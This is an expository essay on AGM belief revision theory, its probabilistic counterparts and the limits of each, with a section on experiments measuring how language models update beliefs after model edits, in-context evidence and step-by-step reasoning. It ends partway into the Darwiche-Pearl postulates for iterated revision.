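# AGM Belief Revision and the Rational Updating of AI World Models and Values

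## What do the AGM rules require of an agent that changes its beliefs?

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, especially something that contradicts what it already believes. The field lies between philosophical logic and computer science, and AGM theory has dominated it since the mid-1980s. The theory is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who introduced it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985), published in the Journal of Symbolic Logic. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) still calls it the "gold standard" of the field. The theory consists of postulates, which are conditions that every rational change of belief must meet, and constructions, which are methods for making changes that meet them.

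Alchourrón and Makinson came to belief revision from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from studying the link between belief change and conditional sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives a legal example in which a regulation has two rules: Brasilia is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be located in the capital. The legislature then enacts a rule that the administration must be located in Rio de Janeiro. Neither old rule contradicts the new one by itself, but together they imply that the administration must be in Brasilia, so at least one of them has to be removed. Logic does not determine whether a lawyer should strike out the first, the second or both.

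### Belief sets and three kinds of change

AGM theory represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences in a formal language, where ¬p means "not p", p∧q "p and q", p∨q "p or q", p→q "if p then q", and p↔q "p if and only if q". Cn(X) is the set of everything that follows logically from X. A belief set is a set K that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K).

An agent can change its belief set K in three ways. Expansion, K+p = Cn(K∪{p}), adds p and its consequences and removes nothing. If K contains ¬p, expansion produces a contradiction, and the agent ends up believing every sentence in the language, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Contraction, K÷p, removes beliefs until p no longer follows, and adds nothing. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) gives the example of a prosecutor who believes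 a defendant is guilty because of a confession, then discovers that the confession was extorted and returns to an open mind. Revision, K∗p, adds p and removes whatever beliefs it must to keep the result consistent.

Suppose an agent believes that Tweety is a bird (b) and that if Tweety is a bird, it flies (b→f). The agent therefore also believes that Tweety flies (f). Then it learns that Tweety does not fly (¬f). As in the Brazilian case, two premises imply a conclusion, and the new information contradicts only the conclusion.

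The requirement K = Cn(K) is a heavy idealization because it makes the agent a perfect logician. The philosopher Isaac Levi softened it by reading a belief set as everything a person is committed to believing, which is more than she has in mind at any moment. On this reading, the theory describes her commitments, and she falls short of them when she overlooks a consequence of her beliefs. Levi's reading does not solve the problem of the sets' size. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, lists infinite belief sets among the standing objections because no agent with limited resources can store or compute with them. Closure also erases the difference between a belief held in its own right and one that only follows from other beliefs, which matters a good deal below.

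### The postulates for revision

Gärdenfors formulated six basic postulates for revision and two supplementary ones, Superexpansion and Subexpansion.

| Postulate | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | The agent gains no belief beyond what p and its old beliefs jointly imply. |
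| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If p is consistent with K, the agent adds p and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | K∗p is consistent if p is consistent | Only a self-contradictory input leads to contradictory beliefs. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q is a logical truth, then K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the input makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together yields nothing that revising by p and then adding q would not yield. |
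| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q is consistent with the result of revising by p, learning p and q together yields everything that revising by p and then adding q would yield. |

Success is the most controversial of the six basic postulates, since an agent might reasonably refuse some inputs. Vacuity includes a rule called Preservation, which requires the agent to keep all its old beliefs when the new sentence is consistent with K.

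The basic postulates require little in the Tweety case. The agent believes f, so ¬f contradicts K and the condition in Vacuity fails. Inclusion holds trivially, because K+¬f is the whole language. The result must still be a consistent belief set containing ¬f. If b and f are the only atomic sentences in the language, exactly three sets meet this requirement. In one, Tweety is a flightless bird. In another, Tweety is not a bird, which follows from ¬f if the agent keeps the rule b→f. In the last, the agent believes ¬f and has no opinion on whether Tweety is a bird. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* reports this looseness as the main criticism of the postulates, because they do not seem to make the agent keep as much as possible of its old beliefs when the input contradicts K, which is where one would most want them to.

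The supplementary postulates require an agent's responses to different inputs to be coherent with each other. Suppose the agent, on learning only that Tweety is not both a bird and a flyer, would conclude that Tweety is a flightless bird. Because that conclusion is consistent with ¬f (Tweety does not fly), Superexpansion and Subexpansion require the agent to reach the same conclusion on learning ¬f itself. The basic postulates alone would allow it to conclude instead that Tweety is not a bird.

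### Contraction and the Levi identity

Contraction has similar postulates. Closure and Extensionality carry over. Inclusion requires K÷p ⊆ K, so giving up a belief adds no new ones, and Vacuity leaves K unchanged if p was not in it. Success requires that the contracted set no longer imply p, unless p is a logical truth, which every belief set contains. The sixth basic postulate, Recovery, requires K ⊆ (K÷p)+p, so if the agent gives up p and then simply adds it back, every old belief returns.

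Two supplementary postulates concern giving up a conjunction. Conjunctive overlap requires an agent contracting by p∧q to keep every belief it would keep both when contracting by p and when contracting by q. Conjunctive inclusion requires that if the agent gives up p when contracting by p∧q, it would also keep all its remaining beliefs when contracting by p alone.

Revision then reduces to contraction and expansion through the Levi identity:

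K∗p = (K÷¬p)+p

To revise its beliefs, the agent first gives up the negation of the new information and then adds the new information. To revise by ¬f, for example, it contracts by f and then expands by ¬f. The Harper identity, K÷p = K ∩ (K∗¬p), defines contraction in terms of revision. When the agent gives up p, it keeps whatever it believes now and would still believe after learning ¬p. Defining each operation in terms of the other in this way depends on classical logic. In *General Belief Revision*, Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran extended AGM revision to much weaker logics and found that revision and contraction are independent operations in those logics.

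### Partial meet contraction

The postulates state conditions on contraction but don't give a method for it. Alchourrón and Makinson had studied contractions that keep as much of K as possible. In their 1985 paper, Alchourrón and colleagues generalized these into a class wide enough to match Gärdenfors's earlier postulates.

It starts from the remainders of K by p, which are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p. "Largest" means that putting back any other member of K would make p follow again. With only b and f in the language, and counting logically equivalent sentences as one, the agent's belief set has eight members: b, f, b∧f, b∨f, b→f, f→b, b↔f, and the logical truth. To stop believing f it must drop f and b∧f. It must also break up any pair that jointly implies f, and b together with b→f is such a pair. There are two ways to do this while losing as little as possible:

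- Keep b, and with it b∨f and f→b. This is the remainder Cn(b).
- Keep b↔f, and with it b→f and f→b. This is the remainder Cn(b↔f).

Next, a selection function picks one or more remainders that are most worth keeping. The contraction K÷p is the intersection, or "meet", of the selected remainders, so the agent retains a belief only if every selected remainder contains it. If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, and K stays as it is.

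If the agent selects Cn(b) and then adds ¬f, as the Levi identity directs, it believes Tweety is a flightless bird. If it selects Cn(b↔f), adding ¬f gives ¬b, so it believes Tweety is not a bird. If it selects both, it keeps only the beliefs they share, Cn(f→b). Since ¬f already implies f→b, adding ¬f gives just Cn(¬f).

An agent may select several remainders, even though selecting one would preserve more, because always selecting exactly one, called maxichoice contraction, has a bizarre consequence. Suppose the language has a third sentence, r, "it is raining in Lima", on which the agent has no view. Since the agent believes f, closure puts f∨r and f∨¬r into K as well. Together these imply f, so contracting by f must remove one of them, but a single remainder always keeps the other. If it keeps f∨r, the agent concludes r when it then adds ¬f, even though ¬f is no evidence about the weather.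 In general, after any revision that contradicts K, a maxichoice agent has an opinion on every sentence in the language.

Full meet contraction, which selects every remainder, fails in the opposite way. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) points out that full meet revision satisfies all eight postulates but still discards every prior belief whenever the input contradicts K. The philosopher Hans Rott calls it "amnesic". An agent that believed Tweety flies and then learned otherwise would also forget the capital of France. Partial meet contraction includes both extremes and everything between them.

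The central result of the 1985 paper is a representation theorem. It states that an operation on a belief set K is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies Closure, Success, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality and Recovery. Partial meet contractions are the operations generated by selection functions. Through the Levi identity, the six basic revision postulates characterize partial meet revision in the same way. But the theorem does not single out one of the permitted operations. Delgrande and colleagues point out that the framework does not determine a unique revision function and, beyond its constraints, gives no advice on how to build one.

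### Entrenchment and spheres

A selection function may favor one kind of remainder for one input and another kind for the next. The supplementary postulates rule this out. They hold exactly when all the agent's selections are based on a single transitive ranking of remainders. Two other constructions describe the operations that satisfy these postulates in terms that are easier to interpret.

Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent would be to give them up. Here p ≤ q means that p is at most as entrenched as q. The ranking must be transitive. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because an agent cannot drop q and keep p. A conjunction is at least as entrenched as one of its conjuncts, since an agent that gives up p∧q must give up p or q. Sentences outside a consistent K rank lowest, and only logical truths rank highest. A belief q then survives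 contraction by p exactly when p is less entrenched than p∨q, or when p is a logical truth and nothing changes.

An example shows how the condition on p∨q works. When the agent gives up f (Tweety flies), it keeps b (Tweety is a bird) if f < (f∨b), and it keeps the rule b→f if f < (b→f), because f∨(b→f) is equivalent to b→f. Since f∨b and b→f jointly imply f, they cannot both be more entrenched than f, so the agent keeps b, keeps the rule, or keeps neither. Gärdenfors advised protecting beliefs with great explanatory power, so that laws of nature outrank single facts. Applied mechanically, this guideline would keep the rule and give up the belief that Tweety is a bird. Anyone who knows that some birds, such as penguins, can't fly will prefer to give up the rule. The formal conditions on entrenchment allow either choice.

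Adam Grove's 1988 construction replaces sentences with possible worlds, which are complete and consistent descriptions of how things might be. The sentences b and f give four such worlds. The agent's beliefs correspond to the worlds where all of them are true, which here is the single world where Tweety is a flying bird. Grove surrounded these worlds with concentric spheres, as the philosopher David Lewis had done for counterfactual conditionals, with each larger sphere adding worlds further from what the agent believes. The spheres define a plausibility ordering, which ranks all worlds and puts those compatible with K first. To revise by p, the agent finds the most plausible worlds where p is true and believes whatever holds in all of them.

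When the agent learns ¬f, two worlds remain possible, one with a flightless bird and one with a flightless non-bird. The agent keeps b if it ranks the flightless bird as more plausible, and keeps the rule if it ranks the non-bird as more plausible. A tie leaves it undecided. Grove proved that revision of this kind is equivalent to revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and therefore to revision based on entrenchment. An agent that obeys the AGM rules therefore behaves as though it had already ranked every possible world before learning the new information. The rules don't specify where that ranking comes from.

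### Recovery and belief bases

Recovery has drawn more criticism than any other postulate. It fits some cases well. A woman who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket seems to return to her original beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample about Cleopatra. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A friend then reveals that the book is a historical novel, and the reader gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child, s∨d. Later a reliable source reports that she did have a child. The reader should now believe s∨d and nothing more specific, but Recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter.

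The problem arises because belief sets are closed under logical consequence. A reader who believes s therefore also believes (s∨d)→s, "if she had a child, she had a son". Recovery requires the contraction to keep that conditional, since otherwise adding s∨d could not restore s. The reader therefore still believes the conditional after rejecting the novel that was its only support. In a worse case from the same source, someone who believes that George is a mass murderer gives up the belief that he is a criminal, then learns that he is a shoplifter. Since being a shoplifter implies being a criminal, Recovery also restores the belief that George is a mass murderer.

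Recovery still has defenders. *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* treats the postulate as a version of minimal change and argues that some condition like it must hold if minimal change is to mean anything. Bonanno defends it by reinterpreting contraction. On his account, contracting by p means keeping only the current beliefs that one would also hold on the supposition that p is false. When one drops the supposition, one naturally returns to the original beliefs. This is convincing for suppositions, but it does not help the reader of the novel, who has lost a source and supposed nothing. Bonanno concedes that Recovery may be open to scrutiny where contraction is an actual change of mind.

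It is also hard to drop Recovery while keeping belief sets. The best-developed attempt, Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's "severe withdrawal", lets q survive contraction by p only if q is more entrenched than p. But then, for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, the agent can't give up at least one of them without losing the other. For example, a scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would have to give up the second belief if she gave up the first, or the first if she gave up the second. Almeida and Casals find no widely accepted weaker replacement for Recovery.

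A more promising response is to give up closure. A belief base is a set of sentences that the agent holds independently, and its other beliefs follow from these. The agent changes only the base, and it holds a derived belief only as long as the base implies it. If the reader's base is {s, d}, giving up s∨d removes both sentences, because each implies it. Adding s∨d afterwards yields a base with just that sentence, so the reader regains neither the belief in a son nor the belief in a daughter.

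Bases also distinguish between agents with the same belief set. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy (p) and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it (q). Abe holds p and q independently. Bob holds p and p↔q (Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it). Their belief sets are the same. When both learn ¬p, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. A theory of belief sets can reproduce this difference only by giving the two men different selection functions, whereas the bases show the reason for it.

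In the Tweety case, whether this helps depends on the agent's base. An agent that has seen Tweety fly might have the base {b, f}. It can give up f only by removing f itself, and it ends up believing that Tweety is a flightless bird. An agent with the base {b, b→f} must still choose whether to give up b or the rule b→f.

### Doyle's objection

Most of these disputes rest on the assumption that a rational agent should keep as many beliefs as it can. *Rational Belief Revision*, by the computer scientist Jon Doyle (1991), questions that assumption. Doyle argued that logic gives no reason to keep beliefs, since an agent can be consistent and reason soundly however little it believes. The reason is economic, as Gärdenfors had acknowledged: beliefs are useful in acting and take effort to acquire. But then the drawbacks of holding a belief count too, and sometimes an agent is better off believing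 less. Doyle's example is Winston Smith in *1984*, who cannot hope to keep feigning ignorance of certain facts and will be tortured if he reveals them. A more ordinary reason to believe less is that a full revision would take too long to compute.

Doyle then let the agent choose whichever belief state it most prefers, and checked which contraction postulates still hold. Closure, Inclusion and Success always hold, but Vacuity, Extensionality, Recovery and both supplementary postulates can fail, as can the Levi identity. Vacuity, for example, can fail because an agent that would rather not believe y may drop y when asked to give up some x that it never believed. Doyle proved that all eight postulates hold if the agent always prefers believing more to believing less.

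A defender of AGM can answer that Winston Smith has a practical reason to be ignorant but no evidence against what he knows, and that a theory of rational belief should consider only evidence. This is a good reply to the torture case, but a weaker one to the objection from limited computation, which affects every real agent. The defender must also explain why conserving beliefs is itself a matter of evidence. It is also unclear whether AGM theory favors having more beliefs as strongly as Doyle suggests. An agent that wanted as many beliefs as possible would use maxichoice contraction and form views about unrelated matters, such as the rain in Lima. Partial meet contraction was introduced to avoid this.

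Doyle also objected to the intersection step, for nearly the opposite reason. If the agent ranks Cn(b) and Cn(b↔f) equally, AGM theory has it intersect them and lose both the belief that Tweety is a bird and the rule, although the agent may prefer either remainder to the result. Doyle would let the agent pick one. Contraction would then no longer be a function, so two agents with the same beliefs, preferences and new information could rationally disagree about whether Tweety is a bird.

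## Does Bayesian updating obey the AGM rules, and do language models update that way?

AGM theory treats belief as all or nothing. Bayesian theory gives each sentence A a probability P(A), the agent's credence in A. The main rule for changing credences is conditionalization, which says that after learning E, the agent's new credence in A should be its old conditional probability P(A|E) = P(A∧E)/P(E). Whether conditionalization obeys the AGM postulates depends on how probable a sentence must be to count as a belief.

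### Belief as certainty

On the strictest way of linking belief to probability, an agent believes exactly the sentences to which it gives probability 1. Let K be the set of those sentences, and suppose the agent learns E, where P(E) > 0. It now believes A if P(A|E) = 1, which holds just when P(¬A∧E) = 0, or equivalently when P(E→A) = 1. So the agent believes A after learning E exactly when it already believed E→A. The sentences that meet this condition are the consequences of K together with E, so conditionalization produces K+E, the AGM expansion. Since P(E) > 0 means that ¬E was not in K, Vacuity covers this case, and the two theories agree.

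If E contradicts K, then P(E) = 0 and the ratio is 0/0. An agent that is certain that Tweety flies therefore cannot conditionalize on learning that Tweety does not fly. AGM revision was designed for this kind of case. Conditionalization has no counterpart to contraction either. If P(A) = 1, then P(A|E) = 1 for every E with positive probability, so an agent that only conditionalizes never stops being certain of anything. Shear and Fitelson, in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision* (2018), accordingly describe conditionalization as the probabilistic analogue of expansion.

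Popper functions, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, fill the gap. Ordinary probability theory defines P(A|E) from unconditional probabilities, but a Popper function takes conditional probability as basic and can give P(A|E) a value even when P(E) = 0. It must obey the product rule P(A∧B|E) = P(A|E) × P(B|A∧E), which yields the usual ratio wherever that ratio is defined and leaves the value open elsewhere. With finitely many possible worlds, a Popper function amounts to a series of probability distributions, each giving positive probability only to worlds that all the earlier ones give zero. An agent who learns E conditionalizes the first distribution that gives E a positive probability.

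In the Tweety case, the first distribution puts all its probability on the world where Tweety is a flying bird. If the second puts all its probability on the flightless bird, then learning ¬f makes the agent certain that Tweety is a flightless bird. If the second gives 0.9 to the flightless bird and 0.1 to the flightless non-bird, the agent ends up 90% confident that Tweety is a bird, which falls short of belief in the strict sense. The series of distributions plays the same role as Grove's spheres. Shear and Fitelson cite a 1975 paper by the philosopher William Harper for the equivalence between AGM revision and the probability-1 part of a Popper function. A drawback familiar from AGM theory is that the agent needs settled opinions about what would be likely in situations to which it assigns probability zero.

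### Belief as high probability

Few people are certain of much, so equating belief with certainty leaves them with hardly any beliefs. The usual alternative is the Lockean thesis, which the philosopher Richard Foley named after John Locke. Under this thesis, an agent believes A if and only if P(A) is at least some threshold t below 1.

This leads to the lottery paradox. If the threshold is 0.85 and a fair lottery has seven tickets, the agent believes of each ticket that it will lose, because that has probability 6/7, or about 0.857. The agent is also certain that one ticket will win, so its beliefs contradict each other. Lin and Kelly point out in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning* (2012) that a higher threshold t leads to the same contradiction in any fair lottery with more than 1/(1−t) tickets.

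There is another conflict with AGM theory that arises even when the agent's beliefs are consistent and logically closed. Suppose the threshold is again 0.85, A is "the train will be on time", and E is "it snowed overnight". The agent's probabilities are:

| | Snow (E) | No snow (¬E) |
|---|---|---|
| On time (A) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Late (¬A) | 0.1 | 0 |

The agent believes that the train will be on time (A), which has probability 0.9. It does not believe that it didn't snow (¬E), which has a probability of only 0.7. Its belief set is Cn(A), so the lottery paradox does not arise. Then it learns that it snowed. The probability of A falls to 0.2/0.3, or 2/3, and the agent no longer believes that the train will be on time. This violates Preservation, because snow was consistent with everything the agent believed. Yet dropping the belief seems sensible, since snow is evidence that the train will be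 late.

The agent still satisfies Inclusion, the other half of Vacuity. P(E→A) is never lower than P(A|E), so if A passes the threshold after the agent learns E, the agent already believed "if E, then A". The agent also satisfies Success, because P(E|E) = 1. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) finds that a different updating method, under which learning something already believed changes nothing, likewise satisfies Success and Inclusion but violates Preservation.

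Under conditionalization, an agent can also lose a belief by learning something it already believes. The agent was less than certain of what it learned, so it still gains information. Shear and Fitelson prove that if E and X both have probability at least t, then P(X|E) is at least (2t−1)/t. They also prove that an agent with a logically closed belief set never loses a belief in this way. Their result does not apply to the train case because the agent did not already believe that it had snowed.

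If the belief set is not closed and the threshold is low, the agent can even switch from believing X to believing ¬X. Let t = 0.6, with P(E∧X) = 0.2, P(E∧¬X) = 0.4 and P(¬E∧X) = 0.4. The agent believes both E and X, at 0.6 each. After learning E, it gives ¬X a probability of 2/3, so it now believes ¬X. Such reversals are impossible when (2t−1)/t exceeds 1−t, that is, when t is above (√5−1)/2, or about 0.618. Shear and Fitelson call this number, the inverse of the golden ratio, the "golden threshold". *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) examines five principles that AGM theory validates and finds that Lockean theories validate only one, and only above this threshold.

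### What to give up

Shear and Fitelson keep the Lockean thesis and accept that a rational agent's beliefs may sometimes be inconsistent or not closed under logical consequence. They support the thesis by treating belief as a bet. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one is worth −w, believing A has an expected value of P(A) − w(1−P(A)), which is at least zero when P(A) is at least w/(1+w). A threshold of 0.85 means a false belief is about 5.7 times as bad as a true one is good. On this account, the agent should drop its belief about the train because the belief is no longer a good bet after the snow. The drawback is that such an agent cannot safely reason from its beliefs alone, since it may believe two premises but not their conjunction.

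Lin and Kelly want beliefs that an agent can reason with after putting the probabilities aside. They therefore require "tracking", which means that revising one's beliefs by E gives the same result as conditionalizing on E and then working out what to believe. Lockean rules have trouble meeting this requirement even when the beliefs are closed under logic. Suppose ticket 1 wins with probability 1/2, tickets 2 and 3 win with probability 1/4 each, and the threshold for belief is 3/4. The agent believes that tickets 2 and 3 will each lose, so it concludes that ticket 1 will win. It then learns that ticket 3 has been withdrawn. This evidence raises the probability that ticket 1 wins to 2/3, but the agent stops believing that it will win, because the probability that ticket 2 loses has fallen to 2/3, below the threshold.

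Giving different propositions different thresholds can prevent this, but it creates another problem. The agent may not believe that ticket 2 loses, even though it would believe this whatever it learned about ticket 3. Lin and Kelly prove that, with at least three tickets and thresholds below 1, every combination of thresholds produces at least one of the two problems.

Their main theorem is that, for any question with three or more possible answers, no "sensible" rule for turning probabilities into beliefs can track conditionalization and also satisfy both of the AGM postulates Inclusion and Preservation. A sensible rule never yields a contradiction. It sometimes accepts a complete answer and sometimes only a disjunction of answers, each over a whole region of probability assignments rather than only at isolated points. Once it accepts an answer, it continues to accept that answer as probability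 shifts toward it. These conditions are weak, so it is hard to avoid the theorem's conclusion by rejecting one of them.

Lin and Kelly give up Preservation. Under their rule, the agent rejects an answer if some rival is more than, say, three times as probable. In their example, at most one of two friends, Nogot and Havit, owns a Ford, and Nogot has shown the agent some car keys. If the probabilities are 0.6 for Nogot, 0.25 for Havit and 0.15 for nobody, Nogot is four times as probable as nobody, so the agent rejects "nobody" and believes that one of the friends owns a Ford. Then it learns that Nogot was only pretending to own one. The odds between Havit and nobody are still 5 to 3, too close to reject either, so the agent gives up the belief that somebody owns a Ford, which had depended mostly on the probability that Nogot did.

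The rule tracks conditionalization because learning E leaves the odds between the remaining answers unchanged. It departs from AGM theory because its plausibility ordering is partial. The answer "Nogot" is clearly more plausible than "nobody", but "Havit" is not clearly more or less plausible than either. Grove's spheres do not allow this because they rank every world on a single scale.

But Shear and Fitelson object that the odds rule allows belief in very improbable propositions and depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose one suspect has a 4% chance of being guilty and 96 others have a 1% chance each. An agent who asks "Who did it?" compares 4% with 1% for each of the others, rejects all 96, and believes that the first suspect is guilty. An agent who asks only "Did the first suspect do it?" compares 4% with 96% and believes that the first suspect is innocent.

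The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps the AGM postulates and ties belief to stability. On his theory, the conjunction of everything the agent believes must remain more probable than not after the agent learns anything consistent with it. The belief about the train meets this condition, because its probability is 2/3 even after snow. So Leitgeb's agent can keep believing that the train will be on time, as Preservation requires, but only by lowering its Lockean threshold from 0.85 to 2/3 or less. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) objects that nothing seems to justify this shift unless we already accept the AGM postulates, though it notes that Leitgeb recommends them on independent grounds.

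Stability also depends on how finely the agent distinguishes possibilities. Suppose it separates light snow from heavy snow. The train is always on time after light snow and on time half the time after heavy snow, and the probabilities of the two kinds of snow leave all the totals in the table unchanged. Learning that heavy snow fell would lower the probability of A to 1/2, so the agent is no longer permitted to believe A even before it learns anything about the snow, although A is still 90% probable.

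None of these proposals lets the agent keep a fixed threshold, logical closure and Preservation together. Preservation looks the least plausible of the three when beliefs are less than certain, because the evidence in the train and Ford cases counts against the old belief. It fits best when belief means certainty, and in that case conditionalization satisfies it anyway.

### Measurements on language models

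Experiments on language models have mostly used the Bayesian standard. Some test model editing, in which developers adjust a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argued that model editing is belief revision and has the same problems, including the question of whether a model should accept every edit. To measure how well editing works, they built an artificial world in which they could calculate what a rational agent would believe.

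They used the Wikidata database to generate text containing 100,000 facts with dependencies between them. For example, where a person studied affected what job they probably had. They trained a small model with 83 million parameters on this text and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. Then they edited individual facts and compared the two models' probabilities on 5,000 test cases.

The edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation, the model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. The average gap between its probabilities and the Bayesian ones on these questions grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model could also complete a sentence with the new fact without rating that sentence as true. In AGM terms, editing satisfied Success but not Closure. The model was very small even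 for 2024, and it had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean before the edit, so these results are weak evidence of how a large model handles new information in a prompt.

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested updating within a prompt. In one case, the model estimates the odds that a speaker's favorite author is Shakespeare rather than Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for "social observers". Bayes' theorem determines how far the odds should move, given the probability the model assigns to a fan of each author making that remark. The researchers calculated the correlation between the required and actual shifts across 6,460 such comparisons.

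The correlation rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters, and it closely followed the logarithm of model size (r = 0.906). But correlation doesn't measure whether the shifts were the right size, and every model's shifts were too small. For the Qwen model the slope was 0.48, so evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 typically multiplied them by about 3. Imran and colleagues suspect this is related to their evidence phrases, which are much less probable as text than the names of the authors. They tested only base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and none larger than the Qwen model.

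Another test doesn't require calculating the correct answer. If an agent at 70% expects to be at 80% after further thought, it should move to 80% now. A Bayesian agent's current probability therefore doesn't predict which way it will move next, on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly models' changes of opinion depend on their starting opinions. A positive score means a model drifts further toward the side it already favors. The paper calls this "belief entrenchment", which is unrelated to Gärdenfors's ordering of beliefs.

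The study covered six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, debates from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated how confident the tested model was. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. At 0.103, if one model starts 10 percentage points more confident than another, the gap grows by about one point with each step. Prompting the models to think critically barely helped. In forecasting, higher scores were associated with less accurate predictions.

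Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the reverse. Five newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for the best protein, catalyst or reaction conditions by choosing experiments over ten rounds and seeing the results after each. Another model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each option being part of the best candidate. The martingale scores were negative at every step, so the models tended to back away from their earlier beliefs. A second measure also showed that they overreacted to the data. A Bayesian agent's beliefs should move, on average, only as much as its uncertainty shrinks, and these models' beliefs moved more.

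Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the martingale score. If the judging model overestimates the tested model's confidence at one step, its next estimate will probably be lower, and the tested model will seem to have become less confident. In a simulation, this noise gave a perfectly rational agent a score of −0.035, which became 0.002 after a correction. The overreaction in the biochemical tasks remained after the correction. The flaw also doesn't explain the conflict with the earlier study by He and colleagues, because the noise lowers scores and that study found positive ones.

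A more likely explanation is that the tasks differed. The study by He and colleagues measured what happens as a model reasons without new evidence, whereas the models solving biochemical problems received new results every round. A model might grow more confident in an opinion when it has only its own text to go on, then give that opinion up too readily when data arrive. Prior knowledge seems to matter less, because the models still overreacted when Akke and colleagues removed the chemistry from some of the problems by disguising them as choices among cars, animals and trees. But the two studies also used different models and measured different kinds of belief, and the base models that Imran and colleagues tested reacted too little to outside evidence. Settling the matter would require testing the same models on the same questions with and without new data.

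No published experiment appears to have tested the AGM postulates on language models one by one. *Belief Revision* (2024) comes closest. It cites the 1985 AGM paper and tests whether models can tell whether new information calls for giving up an earlier conclusion. A test of Preservation would be hard to interpret, because a model that conditionalized perfectly would fail it in cases like the snowbound train. Extensionality would be a better test. Bayesian and AGM agents both satisfy it, so a model that reaches different conclusions from two logically equivalent wordings of the same news violates both theories.

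## What happens with repeated revision, and with beliefs about conditionals?

The AGM postulates describe a single change of belief, but agents keep learning. Suppose an agent learns p and then q. If q is consistent with K∗p, Vacuity and the two supplementary postulates imply that (K∗p)∗q = K∗(p∧q), so the agent ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned both at once. If q contradicts K∗p, the agent has to give something up, and it needs an entrenchment or plausibility ordering to decide what. It had one when it revised K, but the 1985 rules return only a new belief set, not a new ordering. The agent may adopt any ordering that puts the worlds compatible with its new beliefs first, however little it resembles the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can define a single selection function for all belief sets, but that this adds no constraint beyond the usual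 postulates.

### The Darwiche–Pearl postulates

Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997) that this freedom permits improper responses to sequences of observations. They proposed four more postulates, each corresponding to a limit on how learning p may change the plausibility ordering. In the table, a "p-world" is a possible world where p is true.

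| Postulate | Condition | In words | Limit on the ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | Learning p makes no difference if the agent then learns something more specific. | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K∗p)∗q = K∗q | Learning p makes no difference if the agent then learns something that contradicts it. | The ¬p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
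| DP3 | If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ (K∗p)∗q | If the agent would believe p on learning q, it would still do so after first learning p. | A p-world that was more plausible than a ¬p-world remains so. |
| DP4 | If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ (K∗p)∗q | If learning q would not make the agent reject p, it would not do so after first learning p. | A p-world that was at least as plausible as a ¬p-world remains so. |

Learning p may therefore make p-worlds more plausible relative to the others, but it must not change the order within either group. Of the four postulates, DP2 does the most to preserve old beliefs. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher (2006) showed that full meet revision, which discards all earlier beliefs when the input contradicts K, satisfies every postulate except DP2.

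DP2 was also the first of the postulates found to have a problem. Darwiche and Pearl originally stated their postulates for belief sets, in 1994. That same year, Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann proved in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* that no AGM revision operation on belief sets can satisfy DP2. Suppose an agent learns a contradiction and then a logical truth. By Success and Closure, the contradiction leaves it believing every sentence in the language, whatever K was, so its final beliefs can't depend on K. But a logical truth implies the negation of any contradiction, so DP2 requires the agent to end up with the same beliefs as if it had learned only the logical truth. By Vacuity, those beliefs are K itself, if K was consistent. All consistent belief sets would therefore have to be identical.

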